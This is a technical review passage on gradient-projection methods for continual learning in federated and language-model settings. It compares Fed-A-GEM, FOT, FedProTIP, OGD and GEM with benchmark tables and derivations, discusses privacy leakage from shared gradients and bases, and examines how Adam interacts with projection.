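Replaying old examples reduces forgetting less when they are scattered across clients. Bakman, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2023) tested this on split CIFAR-100 in *Federated Orthogonal Training*. Storing 100 examples in one place reduced forgetting by 2.71 percentage points, while storing 125 across many clients reduced it by only 0.48.

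Letting each client run a projection method independently can be worse than using no projection. In one comparison on split CIFAR-100, with 50 clients each holding at most two classes, every client built its own GPM basis from its own old data. This reached 34.2% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for plain federated averaging.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, and suppose client 1's old input is (1, 0) and client 2's is (0, 1). Client 1 may change only the second weight and client 2 only the first, so each leaves its own old output alone. But the server's average changes both weights, and therefore both old outputs. Projection may even push each client's learning into the directions that the other client needs. (The bases were probably also inaccurate, since each client had only 100 images per task. Local GPM did worse than plain averaging even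 when the data was IID.)

Three methods avoid this by building one shared constraint from all clients' old data:

| Method | What a client keeps | What it sends besides its model | Where projection happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-A-GEM | Some old examples | A gradient, every round | On the client, when gradients conflict |
| Federated Orthogonal Training (FOT) | Nothing | A random mixture of its layer inputs, once per task | On the server, every round |
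| FedProTIP | The shared bases | Its own bases and task references, once per task | On the client, every step |

### Fed-A-GEM: one reference gradient from many buffers

Fed-A-GEM comes from Dai, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Buffer-based Gradient Projection for Continual Federated Learning*. Each client keeps a buffer of examples, and a round goes like this:

1. Clients train on their new data, and the server averages their models.
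2. Each client computes the gradient of the averaged model's loss on examples from its buffer.
3. The server averages these gradients into one reference gradient, g_ref, and sends it to every client.
4. In the next round, a client applies A-GEM's projection whenever a batch's gradient conflicts with g_ref.

Clients fill their buffers by reservoir sampling, so the method works without a signal that a task has ended. Once a buffer of size B is full, the nth example enters with probability B/n and replaces a random stored example, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. Always replacing the oldest example instead cut accuracy on split CIFAR-100 from 74.7% to 46.2%, about the same as with no protection against forgetting.

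The main tests used 10 clients with buffers of 200 examples. On the MNIST benchmarks each client held two digits, and on CIFAR-100 the Dirichlet α was 0.3. These are the average accuracies after ten tasks:

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100, task given | Split CIFAR-100, task not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.0% | 25.9% | 47.7% | 8.8% |
| FedProx | 67.8% | 25.9% | 47.1% | 8.8% |
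| FedCurv | 68.2% | 26.0% | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| A-GEM on each client | 68.3% | 33.4% | 63.8% | 8.9% |
| FOT | 70.0% | 26.1% | 68.5% | – |
| Fed-A-GEM | 79.5% | 34.2% | 74.7% | 17.1% |

The two penalty methods perform about the same as plain averaging, probably because they anchor clients to recent models rather than the old tasks. They can still help when combined with projection. With 20 clients, Fed-A-GEM alone reached 76.3% on split CIFAR-100 with the task given, and adding FedCurv raised this to 79.6%. With 10 clients, adding FedCurv made no difference.

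Sharing the reference gradient raises accuracy over local A-GEM by about 11 points on split CIFAR-100 when the model is given each image's task, but by less than one point on permuted MNIST. When the task is not given, Fed-A-GEM still misclassifies most CIFAR-100 images.

Dai and colleagues also tested two variants of the correction. Projecting at every step, even when the gradients agreed, reached only 34.0% on split CIFAR-100, below unprotected training. Averaging g with g_ref at every step, which resembles replay, reached 36.0%. Replay gave strong results on a single machine, but there the old gradient was fresh at each step. Here the client reuses one reference for the whole round, about 80 steps according to the paper's count of projected batches. Adding the same old vector 80 times can carry the weights far past the point where it helps. Conditional projection only removes conflicts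 between the gradients, so an outdated reference probably does less harm.

Sending a gradient as well as a model doubles the communication per round. Total communication stays the same only in a variant with half as many rounds, although the paper's conclusion says that the method doesn't increase communication. That variant still reached 74.0% accuracy on split CIFAR-100 with the task identity given, but it scored slightly below plain averaging on split CIFAR-10 without the task identity.

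In a test of Fed-A-GEM without clear task boundaries, clients moved to new tasks at different times. Adding Fed-A-GEM to clients that already ran A-GEM on their own buffers raised accuracy from 69.4% to 77.7%.

### Federated Orthogonal Training: a basis from mixed inputs

FOT extends GPM to federated learning without requiring clients to store anything. The server needs the main directions of each layer's old inputs, taken over all clients. These are the leading singular vectors of a matrix X whose columns are those inputs, but the server must find them without access to X itself.

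At the end of each task, the clients and server therefore hold one extra round:

1. The server sends out the trained model and the basis M that it has built so far for each layer.
2. Client i runs its data through the model, collects the layer's inputs in a matrix X_i, and removes the part that M already covers.
3. The client multiplies the rest by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, G_i, and submits X_iG_i.
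4. The server obtains only the sum of these products, A, through secure aggregation. This protocol encodes the clients' numbers so that the server can recover their total but no individual contribution.
5. The server computes the singular value decomposition of A and adds its strongest directions to M.

Each column of A is a random weighted sum of old inputs, so it tends to point along the directions where those inputs are strongest. If X now stands for the inputs left after step 2 and A has s columns, the expected value of AAᵀ is sXXᵀ, so with enough columns, A and X have nearly the same leading directions. The paper used between one and five columns per dimension of the layer's input.

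For a given model, the sum is also the same no matter which client holds which example. The paper gives this as the reason FOT should cope with non-IID data, though the split across clients can still affect how well they train the model.

On later tasks, clients train normally. The server averages their updates and removes the part inside the protected subspace.

Bakman and colleagues tested FOT with 125 clients on permuted MNIST, 150 on the five-datasets sequence, and 50 on the other two benchmarks. The table shows the non-IID results, with each client holding at most two classes and the network told the task. Forgetting, in percentage points, is in brackets:

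| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 80.1% (9.2) | 62.6% (10.5) | 41.0% (32.9) | 67.7% (21.6) |
| EWC on each client | 81.1% (10.8) | 62.6% (10.4) | 41.1% (32.2) | 68.4% (21.4) |
| Replay on each client | 82.8% (9.3) | 58.6% (14.8) | 49.2% (24.4) | 70.7% (18.5) |
| GPM on each client | 72.2% (22.6) | 34.2% (34.6) | 29.6% (40.7) | 72.2% (16.8) |
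| FOT | 85.2% (2.0) | 66.3% (0.6) | 62.1% (0.2) | 79.2% (0.7) |

FOT almost eliminated forgetting, while EWC hardly helped. EWC is a fairer penalty baseline here than FedProx or FedCurv because it anchors the weights to earlier tasks, and the researchers searched for its best penalty strength. Each client estimated the weights' importance from its own data, so EWC may have the same problem as local GPM.

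However, the replay baseline is weak. On CIFAR-100 it stored 50 images in total across 50 clients, whereas Fed-A-GEM's tests allowed 200 per client. FOT's lead over replay therefore applies to devices that can store almost nothing.

FOT scored 85.2% on permuted MNIST in the FOT paper and 26.1% in the Fed-A-GEM paper. The difference comes mostly from the setup, since plain averaging scored 80.1% in the FOT paper and 25.9% in the Fed-A-GEM paper. The FOT experiments used a different network and ten times as many rounds per task.

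FOT requires knowing when a task ends, but it still works even if clients miss some tasks. When clients saw 60% of the tasks on average, accuracy on split CIFAR-100 was 66.0%, almost the same as when every client saw every task.

### FedProTIP: local projection and task prediction

*FedProTIP* (Cha, Chen and Vikalo, 2025) has the clients do both the decomposition and the projection. After each task, each client applies GPM's decomposition to a sample of its own data and sends the resulting directions to the server, which adds any part of them that the combined basis doesn't already span. During the next task, each client removes from every local gradient the component that lies in the span of the combined basis.

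The combined basis covers every direction that any client sent, including those that matter to just one small client. FOT might drop such a direction because it contributes little to the total. But covering unusual clients can leave less room for new learning. In one test, taking larger samples of activations slightly lowered accuracy, and the paper's suggested explanation is that the extra directions captured noise from individual clients.

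FedProTIP also uses the bases to guess which task a test image belongs to. Let a be the input to the network's final layer, and U_t the basis that task t added there. For each task, the method computes

ω_t = ‖U_tU_tᵀa‖

which is the length of the part of a that lies along task t's directions. These lengths form a short vector. The server compares it with reference vectors that each client computed during training, lets each client's references vote for the most similar task, and uses the winning task's output layer.

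The main tests used five clients and a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. On split CIFAR-100 with α = 0.5, the results included these:

| Method | Task given | Task not given |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| LANDER | 84.2% | 37.6% |
| FOT | 82.6% | 41.8% |
| FedProTIP without task prediction | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| FedProTIP | – | 86.0% |

LANDER trains a generator to produce synthetic examples for earlier tasks. The comparison includes no penalty method, so it doesn't test whether FedProTIP beats a federated version of EWC.

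Task prediction accounts for most of the gain, and its accuracy on this benchmark is at least 97.8% for every task. The paper describes predicting the task from a single test sample, but it also says that small batches make the relevance vector noisier, so the reported accuracy may come from pooling a batch of test images from one task. That would be much easier than identifying the task from one image.

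Task prediction was also less reliable on other datasets. With 20 tasks on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects, the last task was identified correctly only 41% of the time. On DomainNet, where all six tasks share the same 345 classes, task prediction lowered classification accuracy from 28.9% to 25.3%. Sending an image to the wrong output layer reduces accuracy there, while a single shared layer can learn from every task.

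The results without task prediction are a better measure of projection itself. When the task wasn't given, they beat FOT's by 6.6 points with five clients, 1.6 with 10 and 2.7 with 20.

FedProTIP's bases are also smaller than FOT's mixtures: they took up 9.8 megabytes per client after the first task and less after later ones, compared with a constant 48 megabytes for FOT. But the model is about 47 megabytes, and a client that takes part in all 50 rounds of a task uploads it 50 times, so the smaller bases reduce that client's total upload for the task by about 2%.

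### Should the client or the server project?

Cha and colleagues argue that FOT's projection comes too late, because interference with old tasks builds up during local training and the server can't fully remove it. Within the protected subspace, the server can remove all of it. Write client k's total update as a vector Δ_k, its weight in the average as p_k, and the protected basis as M. If every client projects its own steps, then MᵀΔ_k = 0 for all k, and

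Mᵀ(Σ p_kΔ_k) = Σ p_k(MᵀΔ_k) = 0

so the average also stays outside the protected subspace. If only the server projects, it removes the same component directly:

(I − MMᵀ) Σ p_kΔ_k = Σ p_k(I − MMᵀ)Δ_k

The shared model satisfies the constraint exactly in both cases. The two designs produce the same update when each client takes a single plain gradient step from the shared weights.

They diverge when clients take several steps, because each gradient depends on where the previous step ended. Suppose the weight x is protected, the weight y is free, both start at 0, and the new loss is

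½(x + y − 1)² + ½(x − 1)²

A client that trains to convergence without projection reaches (1, 0), where the loss is zero. The server then removes the movement along x, which returns the model to (0, 0), where the loss is 1. Every later round repeats this, so the model never learns anything. A client that projects locally can't change x, so it changes y instead and reaches (0, 1), where the loss is 0.5.

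Both designs leave x at zero, so they protect the old task equally well. Local projection helps with the *new* task, because local training then moves toward a solution that the server won't undo. FOT's convergence argument assumes a learning rate so small that many local steps behave like one larger step, and in that case it doesn't matter whether the projection happens on the client or the server.

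The bounds on forgetting and convergence in the FedProTIP paper don't distinguish between the designs either. They assume that the averaged update lies outside the protected subspace and that client drift is limited, and both assumptions also hold for server projection.

In experiments on split CIFAR-100 with α = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, local projection was more accurate than server projection every time. The paper also reports less forgetting, which the algebra doesn't predict. One possible cause is batch normalisation, because its running averages come from local models that have moved in forbidden directions, and projecting the weights doesn't correct those averages. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and the task given, FedProTIP without task prediction and FOT forgot about equally, by 0.68 and 0.73 points. The difference between their accuracies, 68.8% and 67.1%, was also within the variation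 between runs.

Server projection has the practical advantage that Adam, momentum or weight decay on the clients can't undo it, because it acts on the resulting change in the weights. FedProTIP's guarantee assumes plain projected steps, but its experiments used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero in every direction unless the code projects that pull as well. A system could easily do both, projecting locally so that clients learn something usable and then projecting the average to remove whatever the local projection missed.

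### Averaging under a one-sided constraint

Fed-A-GEM allows updates that lower the old loss, so its clients' updates don't all lie in one subspace. They do all lie on one side of a plane. Each projected gradient g̃ satisfies ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0, and a client's total movement is −η times the sum of its projected gradients. Therefore

⟨Δ_k, g_ref⟩ ≤ 0 for every client, and ⟨Σ p_kΔ_k, g_ref⟩ ≤ 0 for the average

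To first order, the averaged update doesn't raise the average loss on the buffers. This requires that all clients take plain gradient steps and use the same g_ref throughout the round, as they do in Fed-A-GEM.

The result fails when clients use separate references. Suppose client 1's buffer gradient is (3, −1) and client 2's is (−1, 3), which average to (1, 1). Client 1's projected gradient might be (−1, −3) and client 2's (−3, −1). Each is perpendicular to its own client's reference, so to first order neither step raises the old loss on its own client's buffer. But the projected gradients average to (−2, −2), which points directly opposite to (1, 1), so the combined update raises the average old loss as fast as possible for its length. This is the one-sided version of local GPM's failure.

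Even with a shared reference gradient, the constraint covers only the average loss on earlier tasks, as in A-GEM, so one client's loss on those tasks can still rise. The reference is exact only at the start of the round, and the client may take dozens of steps before the server replaces it.

### Projecting prompts instead of weights

For a large pre-trained network, storing bases for every layer and projecting every gradient takes a lot of memory and computation. In *Task-Aware Prompt Gradient Projection for Parameter-Efficient Tuning Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), Ke, Shi and colleagues freeze the network, a vision transformer, and train only its *prompts*, short lists of numbers that enter each layer alongside the representation of the image. Clients train and send about 0.1 million numbers, compared with 11.5 million for LANDER, the method on which Ke, Shi and colleagues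 build.

The server has no access to the old images, so it trains a generator to produce synthetic ones. It runs these through the old model, adds the old prompts, and finds the directions in which the result is almost zero. Clients may change the prompts only along those directions. The method applies the projection only from the middle of the 12-layer network onwards, since the early layers mostly detect simple features that all tasks share. In tests, this worked better than projecting in every layer.

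Clients also train on the synthetic images, and the method averages the prompts with those from earlier rounds and tasks. Ke and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-100 with five tasks, α = 0.5 and no task information:

| Version | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and synthetic images | 64.6% | 23.5 |
| With projection | 69.1% | 21.0 |
| With prompt averaging | 70.5% | 15.4 |
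| With both | 73.8% | 11.3 |

Projection reduces forgetting, but averaging the prompts reduces it more and is much simpler. The paper also lists a federated EWC at 16.9%. That number comes from earlier work that did not use the pre-trained transformer, so it is weak evidence of how well penalties on prompts would work.

### What the shared gradients and bases reveal

Bakman and colleagues cite several attacks that extract training data from individual clients' updates. Every design here also sends information about the old data, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

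Secure aggregation hides individual clients' contributions but reveals their total, which can still leak information about each client. A total over five clients protects each one much less than a total over 50. The FOT paper cites a bound on this leakage that shrinks as the number of clients grows.

Fed-A-GEM's buffer gradients probably need this protection most, because each is a single gradient computed on a sample of stored examples at weights the server knows, whereas an ordinary update combines many local steps. The buffers themselves never leave the device, but they keep old data there.

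FOT relies on secure aggregation for privacy, because its random mixing preserves the main directions of each client's data, and a server that saw one client's mixture could recover them. Even with secure aggregation, the server learns the main directions of all clients' combined data, which in the first layer describe the raw images. Freezing that layer after the first task avoids collecting these directions again, and it raised accuracy on miniImageNet from 62.1% to 62.7%.

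The researchers also added noise for differential privacy, which limits how much the output can depend on any one contribution. With a privacy parameter of ε = 5 (smaller is stricter), accuracy on the same benchmark fell to 60.8%. They added the noise only in the extra rounds in which the server builds its bases, so it doesn't protect the ordinary model updates.

The FedProTIP paper criticises FOT for sharing activations, but its appendix acknowledges that FOT never sends them in raw form. FedProTIP is less private than FOT by default, because each client sends its bases openly and the server can link particular directions, and hence something about the data, to that client.

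The same appendix describes a fix based on FOT's idea. Each client scales its directions by their strength, multiplies them by a random matrix, and submits the result through secure aggregation. With 128 random columns, accuracy on split CIFAR-100 was 85.6%, almost the same as before, and each client sent 16.1 megabytes per task. With 64 columns, accuracy fell to 75.4%, so the directions can't be compressed much further without losing accuracy.

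Ke and colleagues' claim that their prompt method fully protects privacy is too strong. The server sends every client synthetic images designed to stand in for other clients' old data, and the FOT and FedProTIP papers warn that generated examples can leak private information.

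## Whether harmless steps add up to harmless training

Every projection method limits the damage one step at a time. Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so small errors could add up to a large one. Under some assumptions, each step provably leaves no error. In language models, however, projected training has often ended with severe forgetting.

### When old outputs provably stay fixed

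The clearest positive result concerns OGD, which keeps updates perpendicular to stored output gradients. It comes from Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, who assume that the network's output f on an example x is linear in its weights:

f(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x, θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The output gradient is then the same wherever the weights are. Let u_t be the movement of the weights at step t. If every movement is perpendicular to ∇f(x, θ₀), the total change in the output over any number of steps is:

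Σ_t ⟨∇f(x, θ₀), u_t⟩ = 0

According to the theorem, no step introduces an error, so after any number of later tasks the output on each stored example is exactly what it was when its own task ended.

The first assumption, linearity, becomes more accurate as networks get wider. In ordinary networks, OGD's stored gradients go out of date. To measure how much this matters, Bennani and colleagues built OGD+, which also keeps some old examples, recomputes their output gradients after each task and adds them to the store. The table gives average forgetting in percentage points:

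| Benchmark | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 15 tasks | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST, 15 tasks | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Split CUB-200, 10 tasks | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients halved forgetting on rotated MNIST, so outdated gradients were a large part of the problem there. It made no difference on the last two benchmarks, where the networks were larger relative to the data. Bennani and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradients barely changed. If so, outdated gradients can't explain why those networks still lost 13 to 21 points to forgetting.

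The second assumption, unlimited memory, is a more likely cause. The theorem covers only examples whose gradients are stored, and OGD stores a few hundred per task. It also covers only the score for the correct class, because OGD stores only that score's gradient, so the scores for other classes can still rise. The theorem's prediction held up better on the stored examples, where the loss of accuracy shrank as the networks got wider. On CUB-200, where linearity should hold best, EWC finished with higher average accuracy than OGD (62.2% against 57.9%).

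### A learner that cannot forget

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, start from the other end. They define a learner that can't forget, and then ask what it would need. Let K₀ be the set of all possible weights. For each task t, the ideal learner finds

K_t = the weights in K_{t−1} that minimise L_t

So after the first task it keeps every solution to that task, after the second it keeps those that also solve the second task, and so on. If at least one setting of the weights minimises the loss on every task, everything in K_t is optimal for all tasks so far. The learner then solves the same problem as this one, where c_i is the lowest possible loss on task i:

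minimise L_t(θ) subject to L_i(θ) ≤ c_i for every earlier task i

This looks like the problem behind GEM, but the limits c_i never move, whereas GEM's baseline can creep up.

In a linear model with two weights, OGD and the ideal learner can reach the same solution. Suppose task 1 has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and training on it ended at the weights (1, 1). Task 2 has input (1, 0) and target 0.5. Plain gradient descent changes only the first weight and stops at (0.5, 1), which lowers the output on the old example to 1.5. The ideal learner is restricted to weights that add up to 2, so it reaches (0.5, 1.5), which solves both tasks. OGD reaches the same point because it can move only along (1, −1). Peng and colleagues prove that OGD always reaches an ideal solution in linear regression if the tasks share a solution.

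That condition fails when tasks conflict. If task 3 has the input (0, 1) and target 1, no solution fits all three tasks. After the first two tasks, the ideal learner has only the solution (0.5, 1.5) left, so it keeps those tasks and never learns the third.

For a neural network, the larger obstacle is computing K_t, because nobody knows how to find every global minimum of a network's loss. Peng and colleagues call their learner "not realizable" for now. They also show that a learner must keep at least the information in K_t. If it stores less, it may discard the only weights that would also have suited a later task. All practical methods store less, so none is guaranteed to avoid forgetting on every possible sequence of tasks.

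### What a satisfied constraint leaves uncontrolled

Ma and colleagues work out where the remaining damage comes from. Let L be the old loss that matters to the user, Q the loss on the stored examples, and h the reference gradient, which the method may have computed several steps ago. As before, u is the actual movement of the weights, after the optimiser has done its work. Projection ensures that ⟨h, u⟩ ≤ 0. (The sign is the reverse of GEM's because u points the way the weights move.) The change in L over one step is exactly:

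⟨h, u⟩ + ⟨∇L − ∇Q, u⟩ + ⟨∇Q − h, u⟩ + r

- ⟨h, u⟩ is the *cached constraint*, the only term that projection controls.
- ⟨∇L − ∇Q, u⟩ is *probe mismatch*. It appears because the stored examples don't perfectly represent the old data.
- ⟨∇Q − h, u⟩ is *staleness*, the effect of using a reference gradient from earlier weights.
- r is the *finite-step* error, which comes from the curvature of the loss along the step.

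The three vectors h, ∇L − ∇Q and ∇Q − h add up to ∇L, so the formula is the usual first-order approximation plus its error. Summing the formula over all steps gives the total change in the old loss.

Ma and colleagues show how much harm the uncontrolled terms can do by constructing a case in which the stored examples are perfect. The old loss is ½‖θ‖², and the weights start at (1, 0), so the loss is 0.5 and the reference gradient is (1, 0). Suppose the optimiser proposes the movement (0.1, 0.1) at every step. Projection removes the outward component and leaves (0, 0.1), whose inner product with the reference gradient is zero. After eight such steps, the weights are at (1, 0.8) and the loss has risen to 0.82.

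Now the method refreshes its reference gradient to (1, 0.8). The proposals rotate with it and grow in proportion, so the next eight steps multiply the loss by 1.64 again, to 1.34. The loss can keep growing this way forever, even though every step satisfies its constraint. Each block of steps between refreshes multiplies the loss by 1 + r²a², where r is now the number of steps in the block and a is the length of each sideways step relative to the reference gradient.

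Smaller steps alone don't help. With 80 steps of a tenth the length between refreshes, ra is still 0.8 and the loss still grows by a factor of 1.64. But if the method recomputes the reference gradient before every step, eight steps raise the loss only from 0.5 to 0.54, and 16 steps of half the length raise it to 0.52. So with fresh gradients and short enough steps, training is nearly harmless, at least for the loss on the stored examples.

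The same effect can make a classifier's correct prediction wrong. In a second construction, the correct class starts ahead by 0.5 and ends behind by 0.78 after eight training steps that each satisfy the constraint exactly.

### 8,192 projected updates

Ma and colleagues then tested projection on two language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained with LoRA to label film reviews with code letters. They projected the final step that Adam computed, using either 12 or 48 stored examples, and recomputed the reference gradient every update or every eighth update. All 8,192 updates met their constraints within a tiny numerical tolerance.

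Mistral nevertheless kept only 3.80% to 4.35% of the old answers it had got right beforehand. It kept 3.26% without protection and 98.37% with replay. The old answers came from 23 short questions, most of which required copying a value into a fixed format. Qwen kept 99.26% of its old answers without protection, so its results barely test the methods.

The four-part decomposition helps to explain Mistral's result. The table adds up each term over 128 updates, using 12 old examples that played no part in the projection, and averages over eight runs:

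| Method | Cached constraint | Mismatch | Staleness | Finite step | Change in old loss | Old answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | +0.42 | −0.04 | +0.84 | +0.33 | +1.56 | 3.26% |
| Projection: 12 examples, every eighth update | −2.10 | +0.33 | +1.94 | +0.47 | +0.64 | 3.80% |
| Projection: 48 examples, every update | −0.60 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.34 | −0.02 | 4.35% |
| Replay | −6.74 | +0.28 | +3.74 | +1.16 | −1.56 | 98.37% |

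Stale reference gradients cancelled almost all of the improvement that the constraint appeared to deliver. For example, in one update from an earlier run, the proposed step had an inner product of 0.008 with the stored gradient, and projection reduced this to almost exactly zero. But the projected step's inner product with a fresh gradient from the same examples was 0.11. That run ended with none of the 23 old answers intact.

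Fresher gradients and more examples brought the total change in the old loss to about zero, so by that measure the harmless steps did add up to harmless training. But the model lost nearly all its old answers, so stale gradients can't be the main explanation. Part of the problem is that the examples didn't cover enough of the old data, since the loss on a larger hidden set of old examples rose by 0.32. Also, an average loss can stay level while individual answers change. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a single wrong token spoils an exact answer. Ma and colleagues prove that the old answers survive if, at every point in the answer, no token's score moves by more than half the correct token's lead. Constraining the average loss doesn't enforce such a limit.

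Harmless steps are not necessary for harmless training either. Replay had larger staleness and finite-step terms than unprotected training, but it more than offset them by repeatedly lowering the old loss. When Mistral received all its replayed examples in the second half of training, the old loss rose by about 1.0 at its peak, but the model still finished with 97.83% of its old answers.

### Projecting before or after Adam

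All of those projections came after Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

and moves the weight by −ηm / (√v + ε), where ε is tiny. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) The first average smooths out the noise between batches. Dividing by the square root of the second gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size.

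In the matched Mistral test described earlier, Ma and colleagues found that projecting the gradient g before it enters these averages preserved far more old answers than projecting the finished step. The full results, averaged over eight runs per method, add replay and a version with four constraints, one for each category of old question, applied after Adam. All the projection methods used the same 48 stored examples. The strict score averages two further sets of 60 questions, on which the model has to give the exact answer and then stop:

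| Method | Original old answers | Strict score | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.07% | 3.65% | 93.20% |
| Four constraints, before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
| Four constraints, after Adam | 70.65% | 24.27% | 93.55% |
| Replay | 97.83% | 73.96% | 93.80% |

Projecting before Adam was far better with either one or four constraints. Its strict scores varied widely between runs, though, from 0% to 89% with one constraint and from 20% to 100% with four. Using four constraints appeared to reduce performance on the new task, but this was mostly due to one run that reached only 61%, while the other seven averaged 93%.

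Without protection, 886 of the 960 answers to the strict questions began with one of the new code letters, even when the question was a sum. With replay, only 23 did. The habit of starting with a code letter had spread to every kind of question, but that doesn't prove that the old skills were gone.

When gradients were projected before Adam with one constraint, the share of original answers kept fell to 29.9% after 16 updates and was only 37.0% after 64, but it recovered to 97.83% by the end. So projecting before Adam didn't work by keeping every step harmless. With replay, the average share never fell below about 88% at the points tested.

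Single steps did not predict the outcome either. At 40 points in the unprotected runs, Ma and colleagues tried one step with each kind of projection and then rewound the model. With one constraint, the loss on a separate set of old examples fell by an average of 0.012 when they projected before Adam and 0.015 when they projected after it, with wide uncertainty around both. Over full runs, the same choice changed the share of old answers kept by 91 percentage points. Where the projection is placed must therefore matter through its effect on later steps.

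Replay has weaknesses too. When the new task was to describe sentiment in ordinary sentences, replay raised the share of original answers kept from 47.8% to 100%, but lowered the strict score from 99.4% to 90.4%. When the task was to extract data from delivery notes, replay lowered the strict score from 97.9% to 75.2%. On one of the two strict question sets, most of that loss came from answers that had the right content but not the exact form required. Each test had only four runs.

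### Three language tasks in sequence

Ma and colleagues also trained Mistral on three tasks in turn: sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and extracting data into a structured format. Each task lasted 32 updates. GEM computed its reference gradients afresh at every update and projected before Adam. These are averages over two runs, with backward transfer in percentage points:

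| Method | News, when learned → at the end | Sentiment, when learned → at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.0% → 55.5% | 95.3% → 78.1% | −21.88 |
| EWC | 82.0% → 53.9% | 93.8% → 78.1% | −21.88 |
| GEM | 82.0% → 68.8% | 95.3% → 77.3% | −15.62 |
| Replay | 82.0% → 81.3% | 93.8% → 92.2% | −1.17 |

Every GEM constraint held, but the model still forgot a great deal, so fresh gradients and projection before Adam are evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. GEM helped only on news, and the size of that benefit is uncertain because backward transfer was 2.3 points better than with no protection in one run and 10.2 points better in the other. Replay was clearly better than GEM in both runs.

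EWC's result says little about EWC at its best, because Ma and colleagues fixed its penalty strength at 10 without any tuning.

### How Adam's second average weakens projection

Hu and colleagues found that Adam partly undoes a projection applied before it, because Adam scales the reduced gradient back up. How much it undoes depends on the strength of the projection.

Suppose a single weight is the protected direction and its gradient is steady at 1. Adam's averages settle at m = 1 and √v = 1, so each step has length η. A partial projection with strength α = 0.5 halves the gradient, which is meant to halve the step. Once the averages have adjusted, however, m and √v are both 0.5, so the step has length η again and the projection no longer protects the weight.

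In general, projection shrinks both averages' contributions by the factor 1 − α, so the step in the protected direction is 1/(1 − α) times as long as the user intended. This formula is exact only when the protected direction lines up with individual weights and ε is negligible. Hu and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not a theorem about Adam, but their measurements were within 8% of its predictions for eight values of α between 0.1 and 0.8. At α = 0.5, steps were 2.14 times as long as intended, against a predicted 2.

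The formula fails at α = 1, when projection removes the protected part completely. In the single-weight example, the gradient is then zero, so there is no step to enlarge.

To check that the second average, v, causes forgetting, they fed the projected gradient to m in every case and changed only v. As the enlargement fell from 2.11 to 1.63 and then to 1, the forgetting score fell from 11.0 to 9.9 and then to 9.1. Multiplying the projected squares by about 4.3, which nearly removes the enlargement, brought the score down to 9.4.

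Besides feeding the original gradient to v, the full repair adjusts the strength of the projection. If s is a running average of the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the protected subspace, then:

α = 0.5 × (1 − s)

Protection therefore weakens as the new gradients overlap more with the old directions. The table gives the forgetting score, where lower is better, for the ordinary sequence of eight kinds of text and for a sequence chosen to have high overlap:

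| Method | Ordinary sequence | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| EWC | 11.5 | – |
| Null-space projection (Wang and colleagues) | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Fisher-orthogonal projection | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Replay of 0.5% of old data | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Repaired averages, fixed strength | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Repaired averages, adjusted strength | 9.1 | 9.4 |

Adjusting the strength has little effect on the ordinary sequence because the overlap is small, but it accounts for most of the reduction in forgetting when overlap is high. Repairing the averages alone was worse than no protection, while adjusting the strength alone reduced forgetting from 12.6 to 10.8.

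A further experiment, in which Hu and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of old text into the new text, suggests why. When 80% of the text was old, forgetting without protection fell from 12.6 to 6.9, as expected, since training on old text is a kind of replay. With ordinary fixed-strength projection, forgetting rose from 8.8 to 13.1. The projection removed the shared directions whether or not they would have helped the old text, which is the usual weakness of an equality constraint. Fixing Adam makes such a constraint better at blocking harmful updates, but also useful ones.

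The repair helps methods other than projection. Sending only the new data's gradient to v improved replay from 9.8 to 8.7, better than repaired projection. The repair also improved a method that shrinks gradients according to EWC's importance estimates, from 10.9 to 9.7. On the larger Llama-2-7B, repaired projection scored 10.8, better than EWC (14.6) and replay of 1% of old data (11.2) but worse than replay of 5% (9.4).

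Some of the evidence doesn't quite fit the explanation. Gradient descent with momentum has no second average, so a repair to that average should change nothing, yet forgetting fell from 11.8 to 10.9. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the first average, but both versions are supposed to feed it the same projected gradient. Some of the gain under Adam may therefore come from other differences between the implementations. The paper also gives two scores, 12.1 and 13.4, for what appears to be the same control, which puts the original gradient in m and the projected one in v. The score with no protection falls between them.

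### Do the two studies conflict?

Ma and colleagues got good results by passing a projected gradient through both of Adam's averages, which is what Hu and colleagues warn against. But the two groups compared it with different alternatives:

| | Ma and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Projection before or after Adam; one constraint or four | Which of Adam's averages received the projected gradient; fixed or adjusted strength |
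| What they projected | The whole conflicting part, only when there was a conflict | Part of the gradient in stored directions, at every step |
| Main model | Mistral-7B, with LoRA | 256 million parameters |
| What they measured | Exact old answers | Forgetting score on old kinds of text |

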